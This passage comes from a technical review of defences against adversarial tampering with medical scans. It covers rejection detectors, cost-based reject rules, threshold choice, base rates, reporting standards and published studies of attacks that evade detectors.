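Simulations of such systems usually assume that clinicians who receive a rejected case do as well as they would without a model. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians in nine US states. Each decided how to treat nine hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, based on written case histories and chest X-rays. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, alone or together, and each called for a different treatment.

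The clinicians handled the first three cases alone and the other six with a model. One group saw all the model's predictions. For the other group, the researchers replaced every wrong prediction and a few correct ones with a message that the model "defers to you".

For the conditions where the model was likely to mislead, clinicians working alone made the right treatment decision 62% of the time, compared with 50% for those who saw the wrong predictions. Hiding the predictions recovered only part of the loss, and it changed the kind of mistake clinicians made. Those who knew that a prediction had been hidden left significantly more patients without a treatment they needed than clinicians working alone did. The effect was strongest in those who had never used AI in their practice. Perhaps they took the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, even though they had ticked a box to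 confirm that it did not mean this.

A detector differs from this set-up in two ways. It would reject the whole scan, whereas Jabbour and colleagues often hid one prediction and showed the others. It might also tell the clinician that someone may have altered the image, which could make them more careful or lead them to distrust a good scan. The experiment does not show which effect is more likely, but its results are a good reason to test the wording of a rejection message on clinicians before using it.

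A clinic might also want the radiologist to check whether the detector was right. Radiologists are unreliable at this, even when an attacker has changed the anatomy. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021), a generative network added cancerous tissue to mammograms or removed it. Five breast radiologists then judged whether each of 436 images, half of them altered, was real. They recognised between 29% and 71% of the altered ones. They spent between 7 and 19 seconds per image on average, and the two slowest were the least accurate.

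The radiologists then studied 100 pairs of real and altered images side by side. One improved from 35% to 51% on a new set of altered images. Another went from 51% to 65%, but her recognition of real images fell from 65% to 49%. The least experienced radiologist's recognition of altered images fell from 44% to 27%.

Small perturbations are even harder to see than the changes Zhou and colleagues used. A clinic should therefore ask the radiologist for a diagnosis, which a small perturbation shouldn't affect, and check for tampering by comparing the files.

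### Some patients lose more than others

A 5% false rejection rate is an average, and the rate can be much higher for some patients. In Abràmoff's trial, 73 patients had no usable comparison between the system and the expert graders. Of these, 48% had a clouded lens or one that the graders couldn't assess, compared with 10% of the other patients. The paper reports no significant difference by race, but 47% of the 73 were Black, compared with 28% of the rest, and a gap that large would arise by chance only about once in a thousand trials. But 40 of the 73 were missing only the experts' grading, so these figures don't show how often the system itself rejected each group.

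*Retinograd-AI* gives more direct evidence, from a quality checker for retinal images of people with inherited eye diseases. The checker accepted 80% of images from White patients but only 68% from Asian patients and those of mixed ethnicity. It accepted 39% of images from children under 15. The acceptance rate ranged from 93% to 27% depending on which gene caused the disease, so the disease itself may make an image look unusable.

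Accepting nearly every scan isn't a solution. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, human graders in India found 50 of 686 eyes ungradable, 21 of them with cataracts. The AI rejected only four eyes, so it gave results for at least 46 that the graders considered ungradable.

Rejection can also widen the accuracy gap between groups of patients who get a diagnosis. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied models that abstain when their confidence is low, including on the task of finding fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube and miss the fluid in patients without a tube. These patients most need the diagnosis because they may not have been treated yet.

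As the model abstained more often, its average accuracy on the remaining X-rays rose, but accuracy sometimes fell for the group with the lowest accuracy. Many of the model's errors on these patients were high-confidence, so abstaining removed low-confidence answers, including correct ones, and kept those errors. The gap between groups also grew when accuracy rose for every group. On a language task, abstaining on half the examples raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%.

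The models that Jones and colleagues tested used confidence to decide when to abstain. A density detector looks for signs of tampering instead, but it has a similar weakness because it will tend to flag patients who were rare in its training data. Developers should measure the false rejection rate separately for each patient group, including patients whom studies usually leave out. *Artificial intelligence for diabetic retinopathy in low-income and middle-income countries* notes that most studies it reviewed excluded images that human graders had found ungradable.

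### Chow's rule

In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier should reject. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) states the problem with three costs: one for a correct answer, usually 0, one for a wrong answer, C_e, and one for a rejection, C_r, which lies between them. If a diagnosis has a probability p of being wrong, giving it costs p × C_e on average, while rejecting the scan costs C_r. The clinic should therefore reject when

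$$p > \frac{C_r}{C_e}$$

If a wrong diagnosis costs 1, the right-hand side is the cost of rejection, c. With two possible diagnoses and c = 0.2, the system reports a pneumothorax if its probability is above 80%, reports "no finding" if it is below 20%, and rejects the scan if it is in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the same value to show that the exact probability doesn't matter beyond those limits. If c is 0.5 or more, the system should never reject, because the more likely of two diagnoses is wrong at most half the time.

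Missing a pneumothorax is worse than raising a false alarm, so suppose a miss costs 10, a false alarm 1 and a rejection 0.2. Reporting "no finding" then makes sense only if the probability of a pneumothorax is below 2%, because 10 × 0.02 = 0.2. The limit for reporting a pneumothorax stays at 80%. The cost of rejection can also vary, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes it as c(x), a separate cost for each case. Rejecting an X-ray could be worthwhile when a radiologist is free to read it but not when nobody is, even if the probability of error is the same.

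The rule depends on an accurate estimate of p. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites earlier work in which the rule performed poorly because the probabilities were inaccurate. An attacker deliberately makes them inaccurate. In Finlayson's white-box test, a clinic that took p from the model's confidence would have accepted almost all the perturbed chest X-rays. A detector can correct the estimate, because a high suspicion score means that the diagnosis is more likely to be wrong than the model's confidence implies.

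### Putting a price on the two defences

The same reasoning can compare a detector with a robust classifier, as in this example with invented numbers. A wrong diagnosis costs 1 and a rejection costs c. The detector rejects 5% of clean scans and 95% of perturbed ones. The diagnostic model then misdiagnoses 5% of the accepted clean scans and all of the accepted perturbed ones. The robust classifier misdiagnoses 7% of clean scans and 40% of perturbed ones.

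With the detector, an average clean scan costs 0.05c for rejections plus 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for wrong diagnoses. An average perturbed scan costs 0.95c plus 0.05. If π is the share of scans that are perturbed, the average cost per scan is

$$\text{Detector:}\quad (1-\pi)(0.0475 + 0.05c) + \pi(0.05 + 0.95c)$$

$$\text{Robust classifier:}\quad 0.07(1-\pi) + 0.40\pi$$

The table also includes an undefended model, which gets 5% of clean scans and all perturbed scans wrong.

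| | Cost per clean scan | Cost per perturbed scan |
|---|---|---|
| **No defence** | 0.0500 | 1.000 |
| **Detector, c = 0.1** | 0.0525 | 0.145 |
| **Detector, c = 0.5** | 0.0725 | 0.525 |
| **Robust classifier** | 0.0700 | 0.400 |

The detector is cheaper than the robust classifier on both clean and perturbed scans at c = 0.1, and the robust classifier is cheaper on both at c = 0.5. The share of perturbed scans affects the choice only if c is between about 0.37 and 0.45, where the detector is cheaper on clean scans and the robust classifier is cheaper on perturbed ones. At c = 0.4, for example, the detector is cheaper overall if fewer than 7.7% of scans are perturbed.

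The undefended model has the lowest average cost when attacks are rare. At c = 0.1, each false rejection costs 0.1 but avoids an average error cost of only 0.05. Averaged over all clean scans, this adds 0.0025 per scan, while the detector lowers the cost of each perturbed scan by 0.855. The detector and the undefended model therefore have equal average costs when about 0.3% of scans are perturbed. At that share, only about one in 19 rejected scans is perturbed. At c = 0.5, the undefended model has the lowest average cost until about 3.2% of scans are perturbed, and the robust classifier has the lowest above that.

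The example uses the same c for clean and perturbed scans, which is too simple for a clinic without a specialist. Suppose that only 22% of referred patients attend, as with the young people above, and that a diseased patient who stays away counts as a wrong diagnosis. If 30% of patients with clean scans have the disease, c for rejecting a clean scan is 0.3 × 0.78, or about 0.23. An attacker who wants to hide disease perturbs the scans of people who have it, so c for rejecting one of those scans is 0.78. The robust classifier then leads to fewer wrong diagnoses than the detector once 2.7% of scans are perturbed. With a uniform c of 0.23, the detector would have led to fewer at every share.

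### Why the share of perturbed scans is a weak assumption

A clinic can estimate how common a disease is from past patients, and next year's figure will probably be similar. The share of perturbed scans is harder to predict because an attacker decides it. It may be zero for years and then reach 100% on the day an intruder takes over the PACS server. If the share averages 0.1% across a thousand equally busy hospitals, one of them could be receiving only perturbed scans. By the calculation above, none of the thousand should use a defence at that average, but in the hospital under attack, the detector with c = 0.1 would cut the cost per scan from 1 to 0.145.

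Attackers also choose which patients to target. If they perturb only scans where a wrong diagnosis costs 20 instead of 1, the detector breaks even when about one scan in 7,600 is perturbed, instead of one in 340. Attackers respond to what the clinic does, too. For example, if an insurer drops its defence because fraud is rare, dishonest doctors have a reason to start committing it.

Without guessing what share of scans are perturbed, a clinic can compare the losses a defence adds on clean scans with what the clinic stands to lose on a day when every scan is perturbed. In the example, over 10,000 clean scans with c = 0.1, the detector adds losses equivalent to 25 wrong diagnoses, and the robust classifier adds 200. If c is 0.5, the detector's figure rises to 225. The detector's benefit on the day of an attack depends on it still catching 95% of the perturbed scans.

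## Setting the threshold and measuring the detector

The detector in the cost example caught 95% of perturbed scans and rejected 5% of clean ones. A real detector's rates depend on its threshold, so published rates mean little unless the developer also explains how they chose the threshold and which scans they tested.

### Choosing a threshold

A developer can set the threshold using only clean scans, none of which were used to build the detector. They rank these scans by suspicion score and place the threshold so that only a chosen share scores above it. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) did this for a detector that compares the model's predictions before and after simplifying the image, and allowed no more than 5% of clean images above the threshold.

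For a target false-alarm rate of 0.1% and 10,000 clean scans, the threshold goes just below the ten highest scores. With only 1,000 scans, a single unusual scan could determine the threshold. Unlike the noise detector's two-standard-deviation rule, ranking doesn't require the scores to follow a bell curve. This matters more at lower targets, because the threshold then depends on the most unusual clean scans, whose scores are least likely to fit a bell curve.

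A developer with perturbed examples might instead choose the threshold that classifies the most images correctly. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) did so on small everyday photographs. The detector caught 95.3% of the perturbed images but rejected 20.3% of the clean ones, for an accuracy of 87.5% with equal numbers of each. Accuracy is a poor basis for choosing the threshold when attacks are rare. If only one image in 10,000 were perturbed, the same detector would be right about 80% of the time, while one that never rejected anything would be right 99.99% of the time.

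### What the AUC hides

*Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (2016) favors the AUC over accuracy because different users will want different thresholds, but notes that the AUC is not ideal when one class is much more common than the other.

The AUC is the average detection rate over all false rejection rates from 0% to 100%, but a clinic uses only one rate, probably a very low one. Rates below 0.1% make up a thousandth of that range, so a detector could detect no adversarial scans at those rates and still have an AUC of 99.9%.

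Two hypothetical detectors both have an AUC of 98.5% but fail on different scans. Detector A scores 97% of perturbed scans higher than any clean scan, but its scores for the other 3% are indistinguishable from those of clean scans. Detector B scores 97% of clean scans lower than any perturbed scan, but its scores for the other 3%, perhaps from patients with metal implants, are indistinguishable from those of perturbed scans.

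| False rejection rate | Detection rate, A | Detection rate, B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97% | 3% |
| 1% | 97% | 33% |
| 5% | 97% | 100% |

To reject only 0.1% of clean scans, B needs a threshold high enough to accept almost all scans of patients with implants, but then it also accepts almost all the attacks. B is slightly better for a clinic that can tolerate 5% false rejections, but nearly useless for one that can tolerate only 0.1%. The AUCs of 98% and above from Ma's group don't show which kind of detector it built, except where the AUC is exactly 100%, and then only for the scans tested.

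### When attacks are rare

Suppose that 100,000 scans pass through a detector and 10 of them are perturbed. The detector catches 99% of perturbed scans, so it will probably catch all 10. If it also rejects 5% of clean scans, it rejects about 5,000 of those, and only about one rejected scan in 500 is perturbed. In general, the share of rejected scans that are perturbed is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi)\,r}$$

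where π is the share of all scans that are perturbed, d is the detection rate and r is the false rejection rate. Here π is 0.0001.

| False rejection rate | Clean scans rejected | Rejected scans that are perturbed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 1 in 500 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 1 in 11 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 1 in 2 |

A perfect detection rate would barely change these figures, because almost all the rejected scans come from the 99,990 clean ones. The figures for low false rejection rates are also optimistic, because the table assumes that the detector still catches 99% of perturbed scans at each rate. Raising the threshold to reject fewer clean scans usually means missing more attacks.

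When attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even if a detector has a 99% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate. People often overlook this, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy, which Stefan Axelsson described for intrusion detectors in 2000. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) reports that most machine-learning detectors in computer security still raise false alarms on about one harmless event in 100, and only a few manage one in 1,000. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector of malicious commands that produced far more false alarms than the researchers expected when they ran it on live data from many clients. They traced the excess to the base rate.

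A low false rejection rate also makes a burst of attacks easier to notice. If a hospital processes 300 scans a day and the false rejection rate is 0.1%, it expects a false rejection about every three days. Three or more in one day would happen by chance about once in 280 days, so the hospital would have a good reason to compare files and look for an intruder. At a rate of 5%, it expects 15 false rejections a day and would not notice three more.

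The hospital can also check the developer's claimed false rejection rate for clean scans. As long as attacks are rare, nearly every rejected scan is clean, so the overall share of rejected scans is a good estimate of that rate. If the developer promised 0.1% and the system rejects 2%, either the detector doesn't suit the hospital's scans or somebody is attacking the system.

### Detection at a fixed false rejection rate

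*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) recommends reporting at least the detection rate at a false rejection rate of 1%, and preferably the whole ROC curve. It notes that a detector with 60% accuracy could be very useful or useless. If half the scans are perturbed, a detector is 60% accurate if it catches 20% of attacks and never rejects a clean scan, or if it catches every attack but rejects 80% of clean scans.

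Researchers fix the false positive rate at different values, which makes their results hard to compare. *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2022) uses 10% and calls for a stricter standard. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2019) argues that the AUC is not a practical measure of rejection and sets its threshold to keep 99% of the clean examples that the model classifies correctly. It calls this a 99% "true positive rate" because it counts clean examples as positives. Most other papers count perturbed examples as positives, so readers have to check which convention a paper uses.

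Even a 1% false-positive rate is too high for a clinic that expects few attacks and has nobody to read 1,000 extra scans. A developer should choose the rate based on the consequences of rejecting a scan, then report the detection rate at both the chosen false-positive rate and 1%.

The detection rate also depends on how the developer combines the results of several attacks. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* scores each image on its worst perturbed version across all attacks and restarts. If three attacks each get past a detector on a different 5% of scans, the average detection rate is 95%, but an attacker who tries all three gets past it on 15%.

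### How many scans the test needs

If a detector rejects none of n clean scans, the 95% upper confidence bound on its false rejection rate is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 clean scans with no false rejections.

No test set from Ma's group was that large. The kernel density detector's perfect result on skin images is based on the roughly 94 clean ones that the model diagnosed correctly. That result is compatible with a false rejection rate of up to 3.1%, or 3,100 of the 100,000 scans in the example. For the roughly 1,940 retinal images, the limit is 0.15%. Attacking the same images in four different ways doesn't lower these limits, because the number of clean images stays the same.

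An observed rate above zero also needs a confidence interval. If a detector rejects 10 of 10,000 new clean scans, the estimated rate is 0.1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.05% to 0.18%. The scans have to be new because the developer chose the threshold to give the target rate on the scans used to set it.

### Keeping rejected scans in the results

Besides the detection and false rejection rates, a report should give the accuracy on accepted scans and the share of all scans left without a diagnosis. A system can raise its accuracy on accepted scans by rejecting every difficult one, so that accuracy means little without the share left undiagnosed.

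Medical researchers have the same problem with tests that fail to give a clear answer. The usual table for a diagnostic test has two rows, positive and negative, and two columns, for patients with and without the disease. A 3 × 2 table adds a row for patients without a usable result. This one covers 1,000 invented clean scans that went through a detector and a pneumothorax model:

| | Pneumothorax | No pneumothorax |
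|---|---|---|
| **Model reports a pneumothorax** | 171 | 39 |
| **Model reports "no finding"** | 9 | 731 |
| **Detector rejects the scan** | 20 | 30 |

If the developer leaves out the bottom row, sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease whom the test identifies) is 171 out of 180, or 95.0%. Specificity (the share without the disease whom it clears) is 731 out of 770, or 94.9%. These figures exclude 20 patients with a collapsed lung and 30 healthy patients whose scans were rejected. The intention-to-diagnose approach counts the 20 as missed cases and the 30 as false alarms, which lowers sensitivity to 171 out of 200, or 85.5%, and specificity to 731 out of 800, or 91.4%.

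Schuetz, Schlattmann and Dewey (2012), in *Use of 3×2 tables with an intention to diagnose approach*, measured this effect in studies of coronary CT angiography, which images the heart's arteries. Of 120 eligible studies, only 26, with 2,298 patients, gave enough information to construct both kinds of table. Schütz's dissertation on the study, *Die Sechsfeldertafel in Kombination mit einer Intention-to-Diagnose Herangehensweise* (2013), reports that including the patients without a usable result cut the pooled sensitivity from 98.2% to 92.7% and the AUC from 0.99 to 0.93.

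Ma, Suri and Chu (2014), in *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects*, argue that the intention-to-diagnose approach understates how accurate a test is. (This is a different Ma from the one who tested detectors.) In their simulations, among patients with the same disease status, whether a result was missing did not depend on what it would have been. Leaving out the missing results gave nearly correct estimates of sensitivity and specificity, while intention-to-diagnose put both more than 10% too low.

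Their objection is sound for a contaminated urine sample but weaker for a detector, which may reject exactly those clean scans that the model would have misdiagnosed. Leaving those scans out then makes the model look better than it is. Excluding rejected scans estimates how far to trust a diagnosis that the system gives, while including them estimates how many patients get a correct diagnosis. A reader can calculate both from the full 3 × 2 table.

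In *Diagnostic accuracy studies*, Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues reserve the table's extra row for tests that were done adequately but gave an unclear result, and would do so again if repeated. They report failed tests, such as a badly taken smear, outside the table. A detector's rejection of a clean scan usually belongs in the extra row, because running the detector on the same file again will give the same score.

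Shinkins and colleagues also describe a third way to count inconclusive results, based on what happens to the patients next. In their example, 15% of results from a CT test for bladder cancer were inconclusive. With these excluded, 99% of the positive results were correct. But patients with inconclusive results would need the same follow-up examination as patients with positive results, and counting them as positive lowered the figure to 58%. A clinic that refers every patient with a rejected scan should likewise count rejections as positive.

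### Perturbed scans need a table of their own

Intention-to-diagnose underrates a detector on perturbed scans because it treats a rejection as being as bad as a wrong diagnosis, which is rarely true if a radiologist can read the scan. If the detector rejects 950 of 1,000 perturbed scans and the model misdiagnoses the other 50, the system scores zero, the same as with no defence. A report should therefore give separate tables for clean and perturbed scans and show the rejections in both.

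The choice of denominator can strongly affect a detector's measured accuracy. Joel and colleagues, for example, tested defences for their lung CT model on equal numbers of clean and perturbed scans. Accuracy was 75.63% with the detector and 75.76% with adversarial training instead, so they concluded that the two defences were comparably effective. But in calculating the detector's accuracy, they counted wrongly rejected clean scans as failures and excluded correctly rejected perturbed scans.

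The detector caught nearly all the perturbed scans, so about half the patients got no diagnosis. Only about 38% of all scans were diagnosed correctly with the detector, compared with 51% without any defence, because the detector also rejected the quarter or so of perturbed scans that the model still diagnosed correctly. But the share of scans diagnosed wrongly fell from 49% to about 12%, compared with 24% after adversarial training. Whether the detector is better therefore depends on how bad it is to reject a scan, which the 75.63% doesn't take into account.

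### Reporting standards

The 2015 version of STARD, a checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy, includes items on how researchers chose their cut-offs, whether they did so in advance, and how they handled indeterminate results. Shinkins and colleagues looked at 1,156 studies from before that version and found that only 35% reported indeterminate results adequately.

*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) added or changed 18 items for AI. The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist covers whether the data match the system's intended patients, how any external data differ from the training data, and whether the researchers assessed fairness. It has no item on deliberate attacks, so a study could meet every requirement without stating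 a perturbation budget.

*Large Language Models Meet Gynecologic Ultrasound* tested ChatGPT on 300 ovarian and nearby masses. Its main analysis took the cautious approach of counting inconclusive answers as errors, and it separately reported results with those answers excluded. Detector studies could easily report both.

### Faults in the test set

A detector's figures can also mislead when the test counts attacks that never fooled the model, which is a common fault. In Joel and colleagues' test, the CT model still correctly diagnosed 25.6% of the scans perturbed with PGD at the smaller budget, but these scans counted towards the detector's accuracy. If a detector catches 90% of such a mixture, its detection rate for the attacks that worked could be anywhere from 87% to 100%. One sign of the problem is a test that includes a perturbed version of every clean scan even though some attacks failed.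 *Feature Squeezing* avoids it by reporting successful and failed attacks separately. Catching a failed attack is still useful, because it can reveal an intruder early.

Discarding the clean scans that the model misdiagnosed tends to make the false rejection rate look too low, because these scans are often unusual or hard to read and detectors tend to flag them. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* attributes its high false rejection rate to a weak model, which classified only 78.3% of a sample of clean images correctly and gave unstable predictions for many of them. Suppose a model misdiagnoses 10% of clean scans, and the detector rejects 30% of those and 3% of the rest. The true false rejection rate is 5.7%, but a developer who discards the misdiagnosed scans reports 3%. A sign of this practice is a clean test set that shrinks by about the model's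 error rate before the developer tests the detector. Rejecting a misdiagnosed scan may help the patient, so a good report gives separate rejection rates for the clean scans the model diagnosed correctly and those it misdiagnosed.

Some tests score scans in batches, while a clinic usually sends one at a time. If a batch contains only perturbed scans, the detector may pick up a shift across the batch that is too small to detect reliably in a single scan. Suppose an attack shifts a feature by half its standard deviation. A detector that uses the feature from one scan has an AUC of only 64%, but one that averages the feature over a batch of 100 has an AUC of 99.98%.

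Ma's group computed the features for its detectors in batches of 100. This is harmless if each scan's features depend only on that scan. But LID is computed from a scan's neighbours, and if these come from the same batch, the score depends on which other scans are in it. This dependence can't be seen from the published AUC, so a developer should rescore the test scans one at a time and check that the result stays the same.

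When all the clean test scans come from one hospital, the false rejection rate may be much higher elsewhere. Joel's MRI scans, for instance, came from a single institution. If suspicion scores on clean scans follow a bell curve and a second hospital's scanner raises them all by one standard deviation, a threshold that rejects 5% of clean scans at the first hospital will reject 26% at the second. A threshold set for 0.1% will reject 1.8%, which is 18 times the intended rate. The reported figures will still look excellent, and readers can spot the problem only in the description of the data. A hospital can reset the threshold using its own scans, provided nobody has already perturbed them.

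### Unusual clean scans

Even a test set from many hospitals may contain too few patients with rare anatomy to show how the detector treats them. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) reports that about one person in 500 has a horseshoe kidney (kidneys joined at the bottom) and about one in 10,000 has situs inversus (organs on the opposite side from usual). Among 100,000 abdominal scans of different people, we would expect about 200 horseshoe kidneys and 10 cases of situs inversus, as many as the perturbed scans in the base-rate example.

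If the detector rejected every scan showing a horseshoe kidney, those scans alone would add 0.2 percentage points to the false rejection rate, which is twice a target of 0.1%. But a test set of 1,000 ordinary abdominal scans would contain only about two of them.

The diagnostic model may also do badly on these patients. Mayer and colleagues asked 25 vision-language models simple questions about 100 images of typical anatomy and 100 of rare variants. Average accuracy fell from 71% on the typical images to 28% on the rare ones, for which three medical students got 83% right. When the leading models could answer "unsure", they did so for only 2.5% of the rare images. Newer models may do better, and the study did not test detectors. But the results suggest that rejecting an unusual scan could sometimes prevent a wrong diagnosis, even if nobody has tampered with the scan. The rejection message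 should then say that the scan is unusual, not that someone has altered it.

Metal implants, blur from a patient's movement and new scanners cause similar problems, and an average can hide them. If 1% of patients have an implant and the detector wrongly rejects 40% of their scans but only 0.1% of everyone else's, the overall false rejection rate is about 0.5%, which looks acceptable even though a patient with an implant has a 40% chance of getting no automated diagnosis. Each unusual kind of scan therefore needs its own false rejection rate and confidence interval, just as each patient group does, and developers will usually have to collect extra scans to measure them. Simply adding these scans to the main test set would make unusual scans look more common than they are and distort the overall rate.

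## Testing the detector against an attacker who knows it

Almost all the detection rates so far come from attackers who set out to fool the diagnostic model and ignored the detector. An attacker who knows about the detector also has to keep the suspicion score low. If s is the score and τ the threshold, this attacker succeeds with any perturbed scan x′ within the budget for which

$$f(x') \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad s(x') \le \tau$$

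An ordinary test tries one x′ for each scan, the one the attack finds. If the attacker can raise each pixel of a 256 by 256 X-ray by the full budget, lower it by the same amount or leave it unchanged, the number of possible versions has more than 31,000 digits. A detector may catch the version that PGD finds and accept another that fools the model just as well. A high AUC against PGD shows that PGD leaves detectable traces, but other successful perturbations may not leave them.

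In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner evaded ten published detectors by designing attacks specifically to get past them. Medical researchers still went on reporting near-perfect detection of ordinary attacks, made without regard to the detector.

### Why ordinary attacks leave unusual features

Yao, He and colleagues (2020), in *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks*, explain the near-perfect results differently from Ma's group, which pointed to where the model focuses. Their explanation starts from the second-last layer, whose features determine the diagnosis through a weighted sum. In a model with two diagnoses, the gradient for feature z_i is

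$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i} = (1-p)\,(w_{i0}-w_{i1})$$

Here p is the probability that the model currently gives to the diagnosis the attacker wants. The attacker tries to lower 𝓛, the loss measured against that diagnosis. The weights w_i1 and w_i0 connect the feature to the attacker's diagnosis and to the other diagnosis. Since 1 − p is always positive and the weights stay fixed, the attack pushes each feature in the same direction at every step, and it pushes hardest on the features with the largest difference in weights.

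Suppose a feature averages 1 on clean scans with pneumonia and 3 on clean normal scans, and rarely exceeds 5 on either. An attacker who wants the answer "normal" raises the feature at every step and may end at 12, far above the value for any clean scan. A value of 3 might have been enough to change the diagnosis, but nothing in an ordinary attack makes it stop there.

The formula describes how an attack pushes the features, but changing the pixels might not be able to move them that way. Yao's group therefore measured how the features moved and found similar directions across different steps and attacks. With more than two diagnoses, the result holds only for features whose weight for the attacker's diagnosis is at least as large as their weight for any other.

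The second reason is that medical models are unusually sensitive to small changes in an image. The group used perturbations of at most 1/256, about one brightness level, to push the features of a ResNet-50 as far as possible. In one late layer, the average activation on retinal photographs rose from 0.375 to 2.048, more than five times its normal value. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small everyday photographs, it rose only from 0.190 to 0.264.

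CIFAR-10 images have far fewer pixels, which could explain much of the gap but is unlikely to explain all of it. The extended study, *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding* (Yao, He and colleagues, 2023), found the same difference when it added chest X-rays and ImageNet, a standard collection of larger photographs.

This sensitivity makes ordinary attacks easy to detect, but it also gives the attacker room to evade the detector. On chest X-rays, an ordinary attack needed a budget of only about half a brightness level to succeed 95% of the time, compared with about eight levels on CIFAR-10. An attacker with a budget of one level on a chest X-ray therefore has roughly twice what they need to cause the wrong diagnosis. They can use the rest to keep the scan's features close to those of clean scans with that diagnosis.

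### What happens to the detectors

Yao's group used 3,663 retinal photographs and 5,863 chest X-rays to test five detectors against an attacker who knew about them. They kept only the test images that the model had diagnosed correctly, which left about 218 retinal images and 322 X-rays for the final test. Three of the detectors used kernel density, Mahalanobis distance and local intrinsic dimensionality (LID). The other two, a support vector machine (SVM) and a neural network, learned from examples of attacks.

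The table gives results in per cent for ordinary BIM and for BIM with the features hidden, both with a budget of 1/256. The detection rates are for a threshold that rejects 10% of clean scans.

| Detector | Retina, AUC | Retina, detection rate | Chest X-ray, AUC | Chest X-ray, detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 99.0 → 74.2 | 96.8 → 20.5 | 100 → 73.1 | 100 → 6.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 99.6 → 6.4 | 99.5 → 0.0 | 100 → 0.0 | 100 → 0.0 |
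| LID | 99.8 → 78.3 | 100 → 40.6 | 100 → 48.6 | 100 → 1.8 |
| SVM | 99.5 → 28.6 | 99.1 → 0.0 | 100 → 16.7 | 100 → 6.9 |
| Neural network | 100 → 60.0 | 100 → 12.8 | 100 → 31.8 | 100 → 0.7 |

The attack still produced the wrong diagnosis on 99.5% of the retinal images and 90.9% of the X-rays when it was made to hide from the detector.

Kernel density caught only 20.5% of the perturbed retinal images, despite an AUC of 74.2%. Rejecting scans at random would have caught 10%. On X-rays, kernel density did worse than random rejection. LID had the best result in the table, catching 40.6% of the perturbed retinal images, but about 59% of the patients would still have received a wrong diagnosis that the detector accepted.

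The Mahalanobis detector's AUC of 6.4% means that perturbed scans nearly always looked less suspicious than clean ones. An AUC far below 50% suggests that the attacker lowered the suspicion scores more than necessary. A defender could probably catch this version of the attack by adding a second threshold to reject scans that look too typical, but an attacker who knew about it could aim for an average score instead.

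A larger perturbation budget made detection even harder, because it gave the attacker more room to adjust the features. With ordinary attacks, however, Joel's group found that larger perturbations were almost always easier to detect. A developer who tests only ordinary attacks could wrongly conclude that large perturbations are less dangerous.

For comparison, the 2023 study also tested CIFAR-10, where the Mahalanobis detector kept an AUC of 82.7% against hidden attacks even though the perturbation budget was eight times as large. The SVM and neural network detectors kept AUCs above 87%. These results support the view that sensitive medical features help the attacker. Kernel density is an exception, since its AUC fell to 30.1% on CIFAR-10 but only to 71.3% on chest X-rays.

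The same study also tested brain CT volumes with four possible causes of bleeding. The hidden version of PGD changed the diagnosis every time. The Mahalanobis detector's AUC fell from 100% to 0%, LID's fell to 49.3% and kernel density's fell to 61.5%. These figures come from a test set of only about 74 volumes. At very small budgets, the volumes were easier to attack than the 2D images, and shrinking them to an eighth of their size made the attack noticeably harder. Both results fit the earlier argument that having many pixels to change helps an attacker.

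The attacker in the 2023 study knew the diagnostic model's parameters but not which detector was in use, so these results don't cover the best-informed attacker. The attack relied on most detectors looking for unusual features. Knowing the detector can make an attack more effective: one aimed at kernel density cut that detector's AUC on retinal images to 51.6%, compared with 74.2% for the general method. The neural network detector still scored 95.0% against the same attack.

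However, an attack designed for a particular detector is not necessarily strong against it. The attack designed for LID left LID's AUC at 93.4%, while the general method lowered it to 78.3%. A developer who had tried only the first attack could truthfully have reported that LID did well in an adaptive test.

Yao's group also tested whether their measure of how unusual a scan's features are could detect other abnormalities. They pasted artificial lesions into clean images, and the measure separated the altered images from the originals with AUCs between 84.9% and 99.7%. The measure closely resembles Mahalanobis distance, which the hidden attack defeated completely. In a clinic, such a detector could reject scans from patients with unusual lesions and accept the attacker's scans.

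### Five published medical defences

Yao's group tested general-purpose detectors, while Levy and colleagues tested five defences designed specifically for medical images and published at established conferences. They rebuilt each defence, checked that it performed about as well against the original attack as its designers had reported, and then attacked it using knowledge of how it worked. They kept the perturbations within the limits the designers had used.

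Two of the five defences include a detector. One fits a single Gaussian to the features of clean scans, and the other, by Li, Pan and Zhu, combines a detector with adversarial training. The other three are meant to give the correct diagnosis. One uses an ensemble of models that votes, another uses a network that removes noise, and the third adds layers of radial basis functions, which respond only to inputs near a stored pattern. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

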